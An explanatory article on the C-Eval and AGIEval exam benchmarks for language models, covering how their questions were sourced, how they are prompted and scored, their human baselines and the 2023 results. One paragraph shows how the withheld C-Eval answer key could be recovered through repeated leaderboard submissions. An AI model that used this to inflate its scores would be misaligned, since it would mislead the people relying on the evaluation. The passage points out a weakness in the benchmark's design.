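# C-Eval and AGIEval: what exam benchmarks measure in language models, and what they miss about professional expertise

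## Why are language models given human exams?

C-Eval and AGIEval, both released in 2023, are collections of exam questions that researchers use to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. C-Eval has 13,948 multiple-choice questions in Chinese, covering 52 subjects at levels from middle school to professional qualification. AGIEval has 8,062 questions in 20 tasks, some in Chinese and some in English, from exams that include China's university entrance exam (the gaokao), the American SAT and the Chinese lawyers' qualifying test. Developers give a model the questions and report the percentage it answers correctly. Because the subjects include law, and in C-Eval also medicine and accounting, a high percentage can look like evidence of professional competence, but whether it is depends on what the questions test and how the model arrives at its answers.

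A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets anyone compare different models on the same material. An exam-style benchmark takes its questions from exams for people. The OpenCompass Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory says in *OpenCompass* (2026) that fixed datasets are still the mainstream way to evaluate models, but also complains of inconsistent evaluation criteria.

### How a model takes an exam

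A language model continues text by computing a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To give it an exam question, a tester writes a prompt that contains the question and the options and ends with "Answer:". The most likely next token should then be the letter of one of the options.

Huang, Bai and colleagues, in *C-EVAL*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, print an item from college economics that shows the whole procedure. In their English translation it begins "The more the Lorenz curve is convex to the horizontal axis", and the candidate has to finish the sentence. There are four endings:

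- A: the larger the Gini coefficient, and the more unequal the income
- B: the larger the Gini coefficient, and the more equal the income
- C: the smaller the Gini coefficient, and the more unequal the income
- D: the smaller the Gini coefficient, and the more equal the income

A Lorenz curve plots the share of all income that goes to the poorest 10% of a population, the poorest 20% and so on along the horizontal axis. If everyone earned the same, the curve would be a straight diagonal. Inequality makes it sag towards the horizontal axis. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area under the diagonal, so it grows as the curve sags. The answer is A.

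The prompt for this item opens with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about college economics in China and an instruction to select the correct answer. In the zero-shot setting, the item follows immediately, while in the few-shot setting the tester first inserts solved questions from the same subject, usually five. In either setting, the tester can ask for the letter immediately (an answer-only prompt) or for written reasoning first (a chain-of-thought prompt). For chain-of-thought prompts, Huang and colleagues add "Let's think step by step" after "Answer:", and their five examples include explanations that end by naming a letter.

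A script then searches the reply for the chosen letter using regular expressions, which are search patterns for strings such as "the answer is" followed by A, B, C or D. The model scores one mark on the Lorenz item if the letter is A, even by a lucky guess, and nothing for any other letter, including when it got the Gini coefficient right and made a mistake only in the last step. Huang and colleagues left out zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting because models with no examples to imitate replied in no set format, and the script often failed to find a letter.

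GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, answered 67.6% of C-Eval's college economics questions correctly with no examples in the prompt and 71.4% with five examples, giving only its answers in both cases. With five examples and written reasoning, it reached 74.4%. The subject has roughly 500 test questions, so each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points. Neither increase is strong evidence alone, but the total difference of almost seven points is harder to attribute to chance, and it comes from the prompt, since the model and the questions stayed the same.

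*CMMLU* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind another Chinese benchmark, used two methods to get an answer letter from a model. For GPT-4 and ChatGPT, whose internal workings OpenAI does not release, it searched the reply for the letter. For most tests of open models, it compared the probabilities the model gave to the four tokens A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and took the most probable one as the model's choice. This second method always yields a letter, even when the model would have written something else entirely.

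With four options and one right answer per question, a model that knows nothing and picks letters at random should score about 25%. Yet in *M3KE*, a third Chinese exam set, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2023) recorded zero-shot accuracies of 6.2% for one small model and 16.1% for another. They attribute such results to inadequate knowledge, but that can't fully explain scores below chance. Failure to answer with a letter seems a likelier cause. Liu and colleagues report that some models ignored the instruction to output only a letter, and with five worked examples in the prompt, the same two models rose to 19.6% and 24.7%, close to chance.

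Both were base models, which have been pretrained on a large body of text but not yet trained as assistants. A base model has had little or no practice in following instructions, so worked examples show it how to format its reply. Li and colleagues found that examples helped base models but not models trained as assistants. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern on C-Eval. Five examples raised the score of LLaMA-65B, a base model from Meta, from 34.7% to 38.8%, but lowered that of ChatGLM-6B, a chat model from Tsinghua University, from 38.9% to 34.5%. Huang and colleagues suspect that ChatGLM's developers left worked examples out of its instruction training.

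Testers have since moved towards prompts that suit assistants. The *C-MMLU* page in the manual for EvalScope, a current evaluation tool, lists zero-shot chain-of-thought as the default for CMMLU, whereas the benchmark's original results were mainly for five-shot answers without reasoning. Two scores on the same benchmark may therefore come from rather different tests.

### From language exercises to exams

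Until about 2020, the standard tests of language models measured linguistic skill. GLUE, a set of English tasks from 2018, included judging whether one sentence paraphrases another and whether a text is positive or negative in feeling. The best models beat the human score within a year. Researchers wrote a harder successor, SuperGLUE, in 2019, and models beat the human score on it about as quickly. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) recount this history and infer that the tests were missing something, because models that beat people on them were still well below people at understanding language as a whole. They also note that developers were training models on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and a great many websites, but hardly any test checked what the models had learned about subjects such as chemistry or contract law. Newer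 tests of common sense did little to fill this gap, since they covered abilities that almost every child has.

Exams were a ready supply of harder material. Hendrycks and colleagues had students gather 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination, an admission test for graduate school. The resulting benchmark, MMLU, ranges from elementary mathematics to professional law. They chose multiple choice because free text is difficult to grade and has no standard metric, whereas a program can check a letter against an answer key.

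People have also already taken these exams, so models can be compared with them. On MMLU, untrained workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that experts would score 89.8%, but no group of experts took the test. They based the estimate on the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile of the underlying exams (about 87% for medical licensing) and made educated guesses where they had no data. The estimate is therefore a rough ceiling, less precise than its decimal place implies.

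MMLU also distinguished between the models of its day. The three smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to the 25% chance level, and the largest scored 43.9%. The largest version's accuracy ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. The benchmark was difficult and showed where a model was weak, which GLUE no longer did. Later benchmarks kept almost all of its format: a line naming the subject, a question with four options, five fixed examples for the few-shot setting, and a letter as the answer.

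### The gaps that C-Eval and AGIEval were to fill

C-Eval is the work of a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University, the University of Edinburgh and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. By 2023 Chinese companies and universities were releasing language models quickly, but the best available Chinese test was still *CLUE* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2020), which was modelled on GLUE and had nine tasks in sentence classification and reading comprehension. OpenAI had translated MMLU into other languages to test GPT-4. Huang and colleagues argued that even a flawless translation would be inadequate, because a model for Chinese users should know Chinese law, history and culture, and English benchmarks lean towards the domestic knowledge of the places that produce them. Liu and colleagues made the same argument, citing Chinese medicine and the Chinese legal system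 as subjects that a translated MMLU would leave out.

C-Eval's first results give this argument some support. GLM-130B, a bilingual model from Tsinghua, trailed ChatGPT by 12.3 points in science and engineering subjects but by only 1.1 in the humanities. It led ChatGPT by 13.7 points on modern Chinese history and by 9.8 on the tour guides' qualifying exam. A test without Chinese content would not have shown those strengths. But GPT-4, which OpenAI had not tailored to Chinese, had the highest average, at 66.4%, so high scores depended only partly on local knowledge.

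Huang and colleagues made a second, less well-supported assumption. They called multiple-choice questions "a simple but good proxy" for a model's advanced abilities, reasoning that further training could easily turn those abilities to practical use. They ran no experiment to check this, though any inference from an exam score to professional work depends on it.

AGIEval was developed by a group at Microsoft and is named after artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work. In *AGIEval*, Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023) objected to the artificial datasets in older benchmarks, which they thought tested narrow machine skills and had little to do with problems people face. They argued that official exams set recognised standards for human ability. About 12 million people a year take the gaokao and 1.7 million take the SAT, and universities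 and professions use the results. The researchers saw two advantages over MMLU. AGIEval's questions can be traced to official exams, while they considered MMLU's sources unclear, and AGIEval covers two languages. They also reported average and top human scores alongside the models' scores, which the C-Eval paper does not do.

Appealing to official standards is reasonable up to a point, but exam boards set those standards for human candidates, who have a good deal of knowledge and skill that the exam doesn't test. Zhong and colleagues concede that the human scores do not capture the full range of test-takers' skills. They also removed every question that needs a human marker, including essays, so AGIEval includes only the parts of the gaokao that a program can mark.

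Microsoft's AGIEval dataset is sometimes confused with two separate projects that have similar names. AGI-Eval is an evaluation platform and community, listed as an organisation on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The *agi-evals* software package, from agi-eval.studio, runs many different benchmarks and feeds a public leaderboard.

Besides C-Eval and AGIEval, at least four other Chinese exam sets were published by separate teams between April and June 2023. *Measuring Massive Multitask Chinese Understanding* (Zeng, 2023) presents MMCU, which covers medicine, law, psychology and education. M3KE, from Tianjin University and Huawei, starts at primary school level. CMMLU includes subjects outside the usual exam syllabus, such as Chinese food culture and driving rules. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023),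 from Fudan University, draws on gaokao papers from 2010 to 2022 and includes the questions that need a human marker.

| Benchmark | Authors | Language | Questions | Subjects or tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Hendrycks and colleagues | English | 15,908 | 57 |
| AGIEval | Zhong and colleagues | Chinese and English | 8,062 | 20 |
| MMCU | Zeng | Chinese | 11,900 | 51 |
| C-Eval | Huang and colleagues | Chinese | 13,948 | 52 |
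| M3KE | Liu and colleagues | Chinese | 20,477 | 71 |
| GAOKAO-Bench | Zhang and colleagues | Chinese (plus English papers) | 2,811 | 9 |
| CMMLU | Li and colleagues | Chinese | 11,528 | 67 |

GAOKAO-Bench is a useful check on the other benchmarks because it includes questions that need a human marker, most of them open-ended, while C-Eval and AGIEval have none. These make up 1,030 of its 2,811 questions, and two teachers graded each answer. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 earned 72.2% of the marks on the machine-marked questions and 51.9% on the human-marked ones. On the mathematics paper for science students, it earned 53.7% and 24.1%. The two groups contain different questions, so some of the gap may come from a difference in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues think the open-ended mathematics questions require correct formulas and more steps of calculation and reasoning.

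## How was C-Eval built and how is it scored?

C-Eval's multiple-choice format limited which subjects Huang and colleagues could include. For instance, they left out middle school Chinese because its exams consist mostly of written responses. They released their paper on 15 May 2023 and revised it that November, after NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had accepted it.

### Subjects

The school subjects follow the standard Chinese curriculum, without English. The middle school subjects are mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, geography, history and politics, and high school adds Chinese. For the college level, Huang and colleagues chose 25 subjects from the undergraduate majors that China's Ministry of Education recognises. They count 13 official categories of major and report including at least one subject from each. The subjects range from operating systems and veterinary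 medicine to art studies and Marxism. Because one subject is a small sample of a category, this selection ensures breadth more than depth.

The team chose the 12 professional subjects with the help of China's national directory of vocational qualifications. The human resources ministry set out how the directory works in *关于公布国家职业资格目录的通知* (2017), the notice that published it. No vocational qualification outside the directory is valid. The directory lists two kinds of qualification. An entry qualification is required to do a job, and the ministry reserves it for work that affects the public interest, safety, health or property. A level assessment certifies skill in a specialised occupation, but nobody may make it a condition of employment. The 2021 edition, *国家职业资格目录（2021 年版）* (2021), lists 59 qualifications for professional and technical staff, of which 33 are entry qualifications.

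C-Eval's 12 professional subjects cover teachers, lawyers, accountants, urban planners, physicians, tax accountants, tour guides, civil servants, and electrical, metrology, fire and environmental impact engineers. Several, including teaching, law, accounting and urban planning, require an entry qualification. The civil service exam selects recruits for government posts rather than licensing a profession. Huang and colleagues call the 12 subjects representative but give no rule for selecting them.

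| Group | Subjects | Questions | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *By level* | | | |
| Middle school | 7 | 1,409 | 10.1% |
| High school | 8 | 1,594 | 11.4% |
| College | 25 | 6,249 | 44.8% |
| Professional | 12 | 4,696 | 33.7% |
| *By topic* | | | |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | 20 | 4,495 | 32.2% |
| Social science | 10 | 2,845 | 20.4% |
| Humanities | 11 | 2,676 | 19.2% |
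| Other | 11 | 3,932 | 28.2% |

The topic groups correspond poorly to professional fields. Law is in the humanities, alongside art studies and tour guiding. Medicine and accounting are in "Other", with sports science and plant protection, while veterinary medicine is in STEM. To judge a model's medical or legal knowledge, readers need its scores on the individual subjects.

### Where the questions came from

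Most of the questions come from mock exams that were free to download. The team also used small local exams, such as papers that individual high schools had put online. At college level, it added past papers from leading Chinese universities, which students had shared publicly, and about 2,000 practice questions for the national graduate entrance exam. These practice questions came from Weipu, a website that does not offer them free to the public but allowed the team to include them. Huang and colleagues describe them as a minor fraction of the college questions, though 2,000 would be almost a third of the 6,249.

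The team avoided official national papers because a model might already have been trained on the questions and answers. Developers gather pretraining text by copying huge numbers of web pages, many of which contain papers from the gaokao and the national professional exams. The team instead used mock papers and school tests, which circulate less widely. Most of the sources were also PDF or Word files, which Huang and colleagues thought less likely than plain web text to end up in training data. Both precautions reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, since most of the files were still online.

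Avoiding official papers also had drawbacks. Official papers have answer keys backed by an exam authority, and real candidates have taken them. Practice papers may lack both advantages. C-Eval's answers are therefore only as reliable as the practice material, and C-Eval had no ready source of human scores to compare with the models' scores.

### From document to test item

The team extracted the text from the PDF files, then separated each question into its wording, options and answer, with a program where possible and by hand elsewhere. They converted mathematical formulas by hand into LaTeX, which represents fractions, integral signs and other symbols in plain characters, and checked that every formula compiled. They also removed duplicate questions.

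Every question had to have exactly four options, and most already did. The team discarded questions with fewer than four and randomly deleted wrong options from those with more until four remained.

Deleting a wrong option makes a question easier. Suppose a candidate narrows five options down to the right answer and one tempting wrong one, then guesses. The chance of success is 50%. Deleting one of the four wrong options at random removes the tempting one a quarter of the time, which raises the chance to 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 62.5%. Huang and colleagues do not report how many questions they shortened, so the overall effect is unknown. But where the original exam had five options, a C-Eval percentage is not directly comparable with a candidate's mark.

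The correct answers are spread fairly evenly over the four letters, from 22.9% for A to 26.4% for C, so a program that always answered C would score barely above chance.

The authors did all the checking that the paper describes. Nine of the 13 collected the questions and then checked one another's work. One of the nine, Yuzhen Huang, made most of the later corrections to typos and formatting. The paper's account of who did what mentions no outside physicians, lawyers, accountants or other subject specialists. A checker without training in the subject can spot a broken formula or a missing option, but often has to trust the answer key.

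Small errors remain in the questions. In a clinical medicine example printed in the paper, one option for the diameter of dust particles has a stray slash before the unit. That error is harmless, but if the answer key were wrong, a model that answered correctly would lose a mark. Huang and colleagues do not estimate how many wrong answers remain in the key.

C-Eval has hardly changed since 2023. The home page that Huang and colleagues maintain still describes that year's set. The Hugging Face page records an update in July 2025, but the dataset is the same size as before. The answers on law and tax probably still reflect the rules of 2023 or earlier.

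### Three splits

The team randomly divided each subject's questions into three splits. Five questions went to the development split, which supplies the worked examples for few-shot prompts. The rest went to the validation and test splits in a ratio of about one to nine. Across all subjects, the splits contain 260 development, 1,346 validation and 12,342 test questions.

Each development question has a written explanation for chain-of-thought prompts. GPT-4 drafted the explanations from the question, the correct answer and five human-written examples, and three of the paper's authors revised the drafts. In one high school chemistry question, the task is to find the ratio in which to mix a strong acid of pH 2 with a strong alkali of pH 13 to reach pH 11. The explanation converts each pH into a concentration, giving 0.01 moles of hydrogen ions per litre in the acid, 0.1 moles of hydroxide ions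 per litre in the alkali and 0.001 in the mixture. With x litres of acid and y of alkali, (0.1y − 0.01x)/(x + y) = 0.001, so x : y is 9 : 1. GPT-4 was also one of the models tested, so some of its phrasing may have survived in the prompts it later received. Huang and colleagues did not test whether this improved its scores.

The validation split has public answers, so developers can use it to adjust prompts and other settings. A model's overall validation score is a fair guide to its test score. With no examples in the prompt (zero-shot), GPT-4 scored 66.7% on the validation split and 66.4% on the test split. The largest zero-shot gap was for LLaMA-65B, which scored 38.6% on the validation split and 34.7% on the test split. The validation split is less reliable for ranking models with similar scores. Anthropic's Claude-v1.3 was 1.3 points ahead of ChatGPT on the validation split but half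 a point behind it on the test split.

The validation split is too small to be much use for judging a single subject. It averages 26 questions per subject and has only 12 in middle school geography, where each question is worth more than eight percentage points. The documentation for vLLM, a program that runs language models, includes a page titled *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct* that gives error margins for this small Alibaba model. The model scored 80.1% on the whole validation split, with a standard error of about one point. On the accountants' exam it scored 89.8%, with a standard error of 4.4 points, although accounting is one of C-Eval's largest subjects.

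### The withheld answers

Huang and colleagues publish the test questions but keep the answers private, in case web crawlers copy the dataset into training data. To get a test score, a developer downloads the questions, runs the model on them, and uploads a file with one letter per question. The C-Eval site marks the file in a second or two and reports accuracy overall and by subject. Each user can submit five times a day and store ten results at a time. Listing a result on the public leaderboard is optional and requires a separate form.

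The file that developers upload contains only answer letters, so it does not show which prompt they used, how many worked examples the model saw, or whether the model produced the answers. Under C-Eval's GitHub instructions, developers can take each letter from the model's reply or, if the reply does not follow the format, from the option probabilities. Two scores on the leaderboard can therefore come from different procedures.

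A determined user could also work out the answer key from the scores by uploading a full set of answers, then changing one letter at a time and checking whether the subject's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. Two such changes are enough to find the answer to any question with four options. Middle school geography has 108 test questions, so finding its key would take at most 217 uploads, which the limit of five a day would spread over 44 days.

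### From letters to a score

Scoring depends only on the answer letter, even when the model writes out its reasoning. In a computer architecture example from the paper, the model must find the value stored at memory address 2500H (the H marks a hexadecimal number). The question states that this address contains 3500H, so the answer is C. The model instead subtracts 1500H from 2500H, treats the result as the address of the current instruction, and adds it back to 2500H to get 3500H. This reasoning is wrong, but the reply would be marked correct because it ends in C.

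The opposite can happen when a model fails to give a letter. Huang and colleagues write that they could extract an answer in nearly all cases. Yet with five examples and an answer-only prompt, ChatGLM-6B scored 3.5% in advanced mathematics, 4.2% in high school mathematics and 3.4% in middle school mathematics. Many of its replies probably contained no letter that the script could find, as with the below-chance scores on M3KE. If it had scored at chance level in those three subjects, its overall five-shot average would have been 1.2 points higher.

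C-Eval's main score is the average of a model's accuracy in each subject, so every subject counts equally, however many questions it has. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 correctly answered 336 of the 497 test questions in college economics (67.6%) and 85 of the 108 in middle school geography (78.7%). The subject average for these two is 73.2%, while the average over all 605 questions is 69.6%, because economics has more questions.

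- Subject average: (67.6% + 78.7%) / 2 = 73.2%
- Average over questions: (336 + 85) / (497 + 108) = 69.6%

The subject average is higher because it gives the small, easy subject as much weight as the large, harder one, so one geography question affects that average as much as 4.6 economics questions.

Over all 52 subjects, GPT-4 scores 66.4% when averaged by subject and about 66.0% when averaged by question. Averaging the four topic groups would give 66.8%. Differences this small matter only when two models' scores are very close, but the weighting affects what the score represents. In the average by subject, professional subjects have only 23% of the weight despite having 34% of the questions, while the 15 school subjects have 29% of the weight and 22% of the questions.

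### C-Eval Hard

Huang and colleagues also report a separate score for C-Eval Hard, a set of eight subjects they considered especially difficult: advanced mathematics, discrete mathematics, probability and statistics, college physics, college chemistry, and high school mathematics, physics and chemistry. These subjects have 1,597 questions, about 11% of the benchmark.

An example of the level is an advanced mathematics question on the region between the plane 2x + y + 2z = 2 and the three coordinate planes. The task is to integrate (x² + 1) dy dz − 2y dz dx + 3z dx dy over the region's outer surface. The quickest method is the divergence theorem, which replaces an integral over a closed surface with one over the volume inside. The integrand becomes 2x − 2 + 3, or 2x + 1. The region is a pyramid with a volume of 1/3 and an average x of 1/4, so the integral is (2 × 1/4 + 1) × 1/3 = 1/2, which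 is option A. A model has to choose a method and carry out several steps, and a mistake in any of them can lead to one of the other options.

The team selected whole subjects for C-Eval Hard rather than individual questions that models got wrong, so it is a test of mathematics, physics and chemistry, and some of the lowest scores are in subjects outside it. GPT-4's lowest score with no examples in the prompt was 38.8%, in high school Chinese, and it got 45.0% on the fire engineers' exam. Within C-Eval Hard, it got 62.1% in discrete mathematics and 65.1% in high school physics.

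### The 2023 results

The team tested 11 models. Besides those already mentioned, the models included Claude-instant, a lighter version of Claude; Bloomz-mt, a multilingual model from the BigScience project; and MOSS, from Fudan University. Chinese-LLaMA and Chinese-Alpaca were versions of Meta's LLaMA with extra training in Chinese. All the percentages below are for answer-only prompts, which contained no examples except in the five-shot column.

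| Model | STEM | Social science | Humanities | Other | Average | Five-shot average | C-Eval Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.2 | 74.7 | 62.5 | 64.7 | 66.4 | 68.7 | 53.3 |
| ChatGPT | 49.0 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 51.0 | 54.4 | 36.7 |
| Claude-v1.3 | 48.5 | 58.6 | 47.3 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 54.2 | 37.6 |
| Bloomz-mt | 39.1 | 53.0 | 47.7 | 42.7 | 44.3 | 39.0 | 30.8 |
| GLM-130B | 36.7 | 55.8 | 47.7 | 43.0 | 44.0 | 40.3 | 30.7 |
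| Claude-instant-v1.0 | 38.6 | 47.6 | 39.5 | 39.0 | 40.6 | 45.9 | 32.1 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 33.3 | 48.3 | 41.3 | 38.0 | 38.9 | 34.5 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA-65B | 32.6 | 41.2 | 34.1 | 33.0 | 34.7 | 38.8 | 29.8 |
| MOSS | 31.6 | 37.0 | 33.4 | 32.1 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 28.4 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-13B | 27.4 | 39.2 | 32.5 | 28.0 | 30.9 | 26.7 | 24.4 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-13B | 28.8 | 32.9 | 29.7 | 28.0 | 29.6 | 33.3 | 27.5 |

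These figures are now out of date. The small Alibaba model in vLLM's documentation scored 80.1% on the validation split, well above the 69.9% GPT-4 scored there in 2023 with the same number of examples, although the validation answers had been public in the meantime.

In 2023, however, C-Eval clearly separated the models. GPT-4 was the only one to score above 60%, and led ChatGPT by more than 14 points in both settings. Some developers claimed at the time that models with around 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could match ChatGPT after training as assistants. None of the small assistants in the study reached 40%, which Huang and colleagues took as evidence against the claim. On C-Eval Hard, only GPT-4, Claude-v1.3 and ChatGPT scored at least ten points above chance. GPT-4 scored 53.3% without examples, 54.9% with five examples, and 56.8% when it also wrote out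 its reasoning.

Huang and colleagues call C-Eval's four levels difficulty levels, but GPT-4 and ChatGPT both scored lowest on the high school questions, not the professional ones. Averaged across the subjects in each level, GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy was 80.7% for middle school, 60.5% for high school, 66.3% for college and 62.2% for the professional exams. The levels ranked in the same order for ChatGPT. They are stages in a person's education, and a question from a later stage may only ask for a fact that fewer people learn, so a model that does better on professional exams than on high school ones has not necessarily mastered anything harder.

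The gap between Chinese-oriented and English-oriented models varied by topic. Huang and colleagues compared GLM-130B, the best Chinese-oriented model in the study, with ChatGPT. When given no examples, GLM-130B was close to ChatGPT in the humanities and only 2.2 points behind in social science, but it was 7.4 points behind in "Other" and even further behind in STEM. They concluded that more Chinese training data can make up for much of a model's disadvantage in subjects such as history, politics and law, but that reasoning is harder to acquire.

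Two other results in the same study weaken that explanation. Bloomz-mt, which BigScience built for many languages and not especially for Chinese, was also only 1.1 points behind ChatGPT in the humanities and 9.9 behind in STEM. The near-tie in the humanities also disappeared when the prompt included five examples. GLM-130B's scores fell and ChatGPT's rose, which widened the gap to 7.6 points in the humanities and 18.1 in STEM. The comparison also leaves out the main commercial Chinese models of the time, from Baidu, Alibaba and iFlytek, because the team did not have permission to test them and publish the results. The result for one open Chinese model therefore cannot show how far the best Chinese models were behind ChatGPT.

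## How was AGIEval built and what are its human baselines worth?

Unlike C-Eval, AGIEval gives an average and a top human score for every task. Zhong and colleagues released it in April 2023, a month before C-Eval. Their main finding was that GPT-4 beat the average human on the SAT, mathematics competitions and the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The value of that finding depends on who the humans were and which questions they answered. No group of ordinary test takers sat AGIEval's own set of questions for any of the 20 tasks.

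### What the team collected and what it reused

Zhong and colleagues collected only the gaokao and SAT questions themselves, from public websites that also had solutions. These make up 2,506 of the 8,062 questions, or 31%. The other 5,556 come from datasets that already existed:

- **LSAT:** Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *From LSAT*, gathered questions from 90 tests held between 1991 and 2016. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *AR-LSAT*, describe the analytical reasoning part in more detail. Two of AGIEval's authors worked on both papers.
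- **Chinese civil service exam:** Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *LogiQA*, took logic questions from the exam and had them translated into English.
- **Chinese lawyers' qualifying test:** Zhong, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *JEC-QA*, compiled 26,365 law questions. (Haoxi Zhong, the lead author, is not the Wanjun Zhong who led AGIEval.)
- **GRE and GMAT:** Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, built AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems in the style of these two graduate admission tests.
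- **Mathematics competitions:** Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, assembled 12,500 problems from American high school contests.

| Exam | Task | Language | Questions | Options | Original dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaokao | Geography | Chinese | 199 | 4 | New |
| Gaokao | Biology | Chinese | 210 | 4 | New |
| Gaokao | History | Chinese | 243 | 4 | New |
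| Gaokao | Chemistry | Chinese | 207 | 4 | New |
| Gaokao | Physics | Chinese | 200 | 4, one or more right | New |
| Gaokao | English | English, in a Chinese exam | 306 | 4 | New |
| Gaokao | Chinese | Chinese | 246 | 4 | New |
| Gaokao | Mathematics, multiple choice | Chinese | 351 | 4 | New |
| Gaokao | Mathematics, fill in the blank | Chinese | 118 | None | New |
| SAT | English | English | 206 | 4 | New |
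| SAT | Mathematics | English | 220 | 4 | New |
| Lawyers' qualifying test | Legal concepts | Chinese | 1,000 | 4, one or more right | JEC-QA |
| Lawyers' qualifying test | Case analysis | Chinese | 1,000 | 4, one or more right | JEC-QA |
| LSAT | Analytical reasoning | English | 230 | 5 | AR-LSAT |
| LSAT | Logical reasoning | English | 510 | 5 | LR-LSAT |
| LSAT | Reading comprehension | English | 260 | 5 | RC-LSAT |
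| Civil service exam | Logic | English | 651 | 4 | LogiQA |
| Civil service exam | Logic | Chinese | 651 | 4 | LogiQA |
| GRE and GMAT | Algebra | English | 254 | 5 | AQuA-RAT |
| Mathematics competitions | Mixed | English | 1,000 | None | MATH |

The two civil service tasks appear to be the same 651 questions in two languages, which would leave about 7,400 distinct questions.

### Do the questions come from official exams?

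Zhong and colleagues consider their use of official exams an advantage over MMLU. The LSAT questions come from an official exam that real candidates took. Wang and colleagues altered only a small proportion of them, adding a fifth option to questions that had four by repeating a randomly chosen wrong one. The MATH problems also come from real contests, including the AMC and the AIME, two rounds of the American school competitions.

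The civil service questions are also official, but only in the original Chinese. Liu, Cui and colleagues downloaded 13,918 from the exam's website and kept 8,678 after removing duplicates, questions with images or tables, and questions without exactly four options. Five translators then produced the English version and three proofreaders checked it, but nobody ever sat that version as an exam.

AGIEval takes its Chinese law questions from JEC-QA, which is mostly practice material. Zhong, Xiao and colleagues started with 2,700 questions from the national judicial exams of 2009 to 2017 and 30,371 exercises from exam preparation websites. They had 26,365 left after removing duplicates, so at most about 10% of JEC-QA comes from the exams themselves. The answers to its test set were not public, so AGIEval uses the first 1,000 questions of each type from the training set. The proportion of real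 exam questions among those 2,000 is unknown.

AQuA-RAT is even further from an official exam. Its 34,202 original problems came from websites with GMAT-style and GRE-style questions. Ling and colleagues then paid online workers to write about 70,000 more. Each worker saw five of the originals, picked one and wrote a similar problem, in some cases changing little more than the numbers. These imitations make up about two-thirds of the dataset, and about two-thirds of AGIEval's "GRE and GMAT" task if the test questions have the same mix.

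JEC-QA and AQuA-RAT supply 2,254 of AGIEval's questions, or 28%. The claim that AGIEval draws on official exams is broadly right for the rest, but these two datasets have no obvious advantage over MMLU, which also relies on practice questions from websites.

### Only what a program can mark

Zhong and colleagues kept only questions that a program could mark, because they thought only experts could score the rest consistently. They also limited the benchmark to text. That left 18 multiple-choice tasks and two others, MATH and the gaokao fill-in questions, in which the model writes a short answer that a program checks against the key.

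Short answers are harder to match than letters because the same number can be written in different ways, such as 0.5 and 1/2. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote rules for MATH that treat such forms as equal and ignore spaces and units. A program without good rules will reject some correct answers. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning first, it scored 15.3% on the gaokao fill-in questions and 50.7% on the multiple-choice ones. Lucky guesses and differences in difficulty probably explain much of the gap, but strict matching may have added to it.

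### The 2023 results

The team tested GPT-4, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, with either no examples or five, and both with and without written reasoning. For written reasoning without examples, which the C-Eval team had not tested, the AGIEval team used two prompts. The first asked the model to think step by step, and the second repeated the question with the model's explanation and asked for the answer.

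The table gives the human scores as AGIEval reports them and GPT-4's accuracy without examples.

| Task | Human average | Human top | GPT-4, answer only | GPT-4, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT mathematics | 66 | 94 | 64.6 | 95.0 |
| SAT English | 66 | 94 | 88.8 | 85.9 |
| SAT English without the passage | 66 | 94 | 51.0 | 25.2 |
| LSAT analytical reasoning | 56 | 91 | 35.2 | 34.4 |
| LSAT logical reasoning | 56 | 91 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
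| LSAT reading comprehension | 56 | 91 | 85.9 | 85.1 |
| AQuA-RAT | 85 | 100 | 40.6 | 73.2 |
| MATH | 40 | 90 | 35.7 | 47.7 |
| LogiQA, English | 86 | 95 | 49.3 | 57.8 |
| LogiQA, Chinese | 88 | 96 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
| JEC-QA, legal concepts | 71 | 78 | 33.4 | 31.9 |
| JEC-QA, case analysis | 58 | 85 | 31.1 | 29.8 |
| Gaokao Chinese | 65 | 85 | 53.3 | 44.7 |
| Gaokao English | 69 | 91 | 91.9 | 92.5 |
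| Gaokao geography | 65 | 85 | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Gaokao history | 64 | 85 | 77.4 | 76.5 |
| Gaokao biology | 68 | 89 | 75.7 | 71.9 |
| Gaokao chemistry | 66 | 86 | 51.7 | 52.2 |
| Gaokao physics | 71 | 94 | 39.0 | 45.5 |
| Gaokao mathematics, multiple choice | 73 | 96 | 47.0 | 50.7 |
| Gaokao mathematics, fill in the blank | 73 | 96 | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| Reported average | 67 | 91 | 56.4 | 58.4 |

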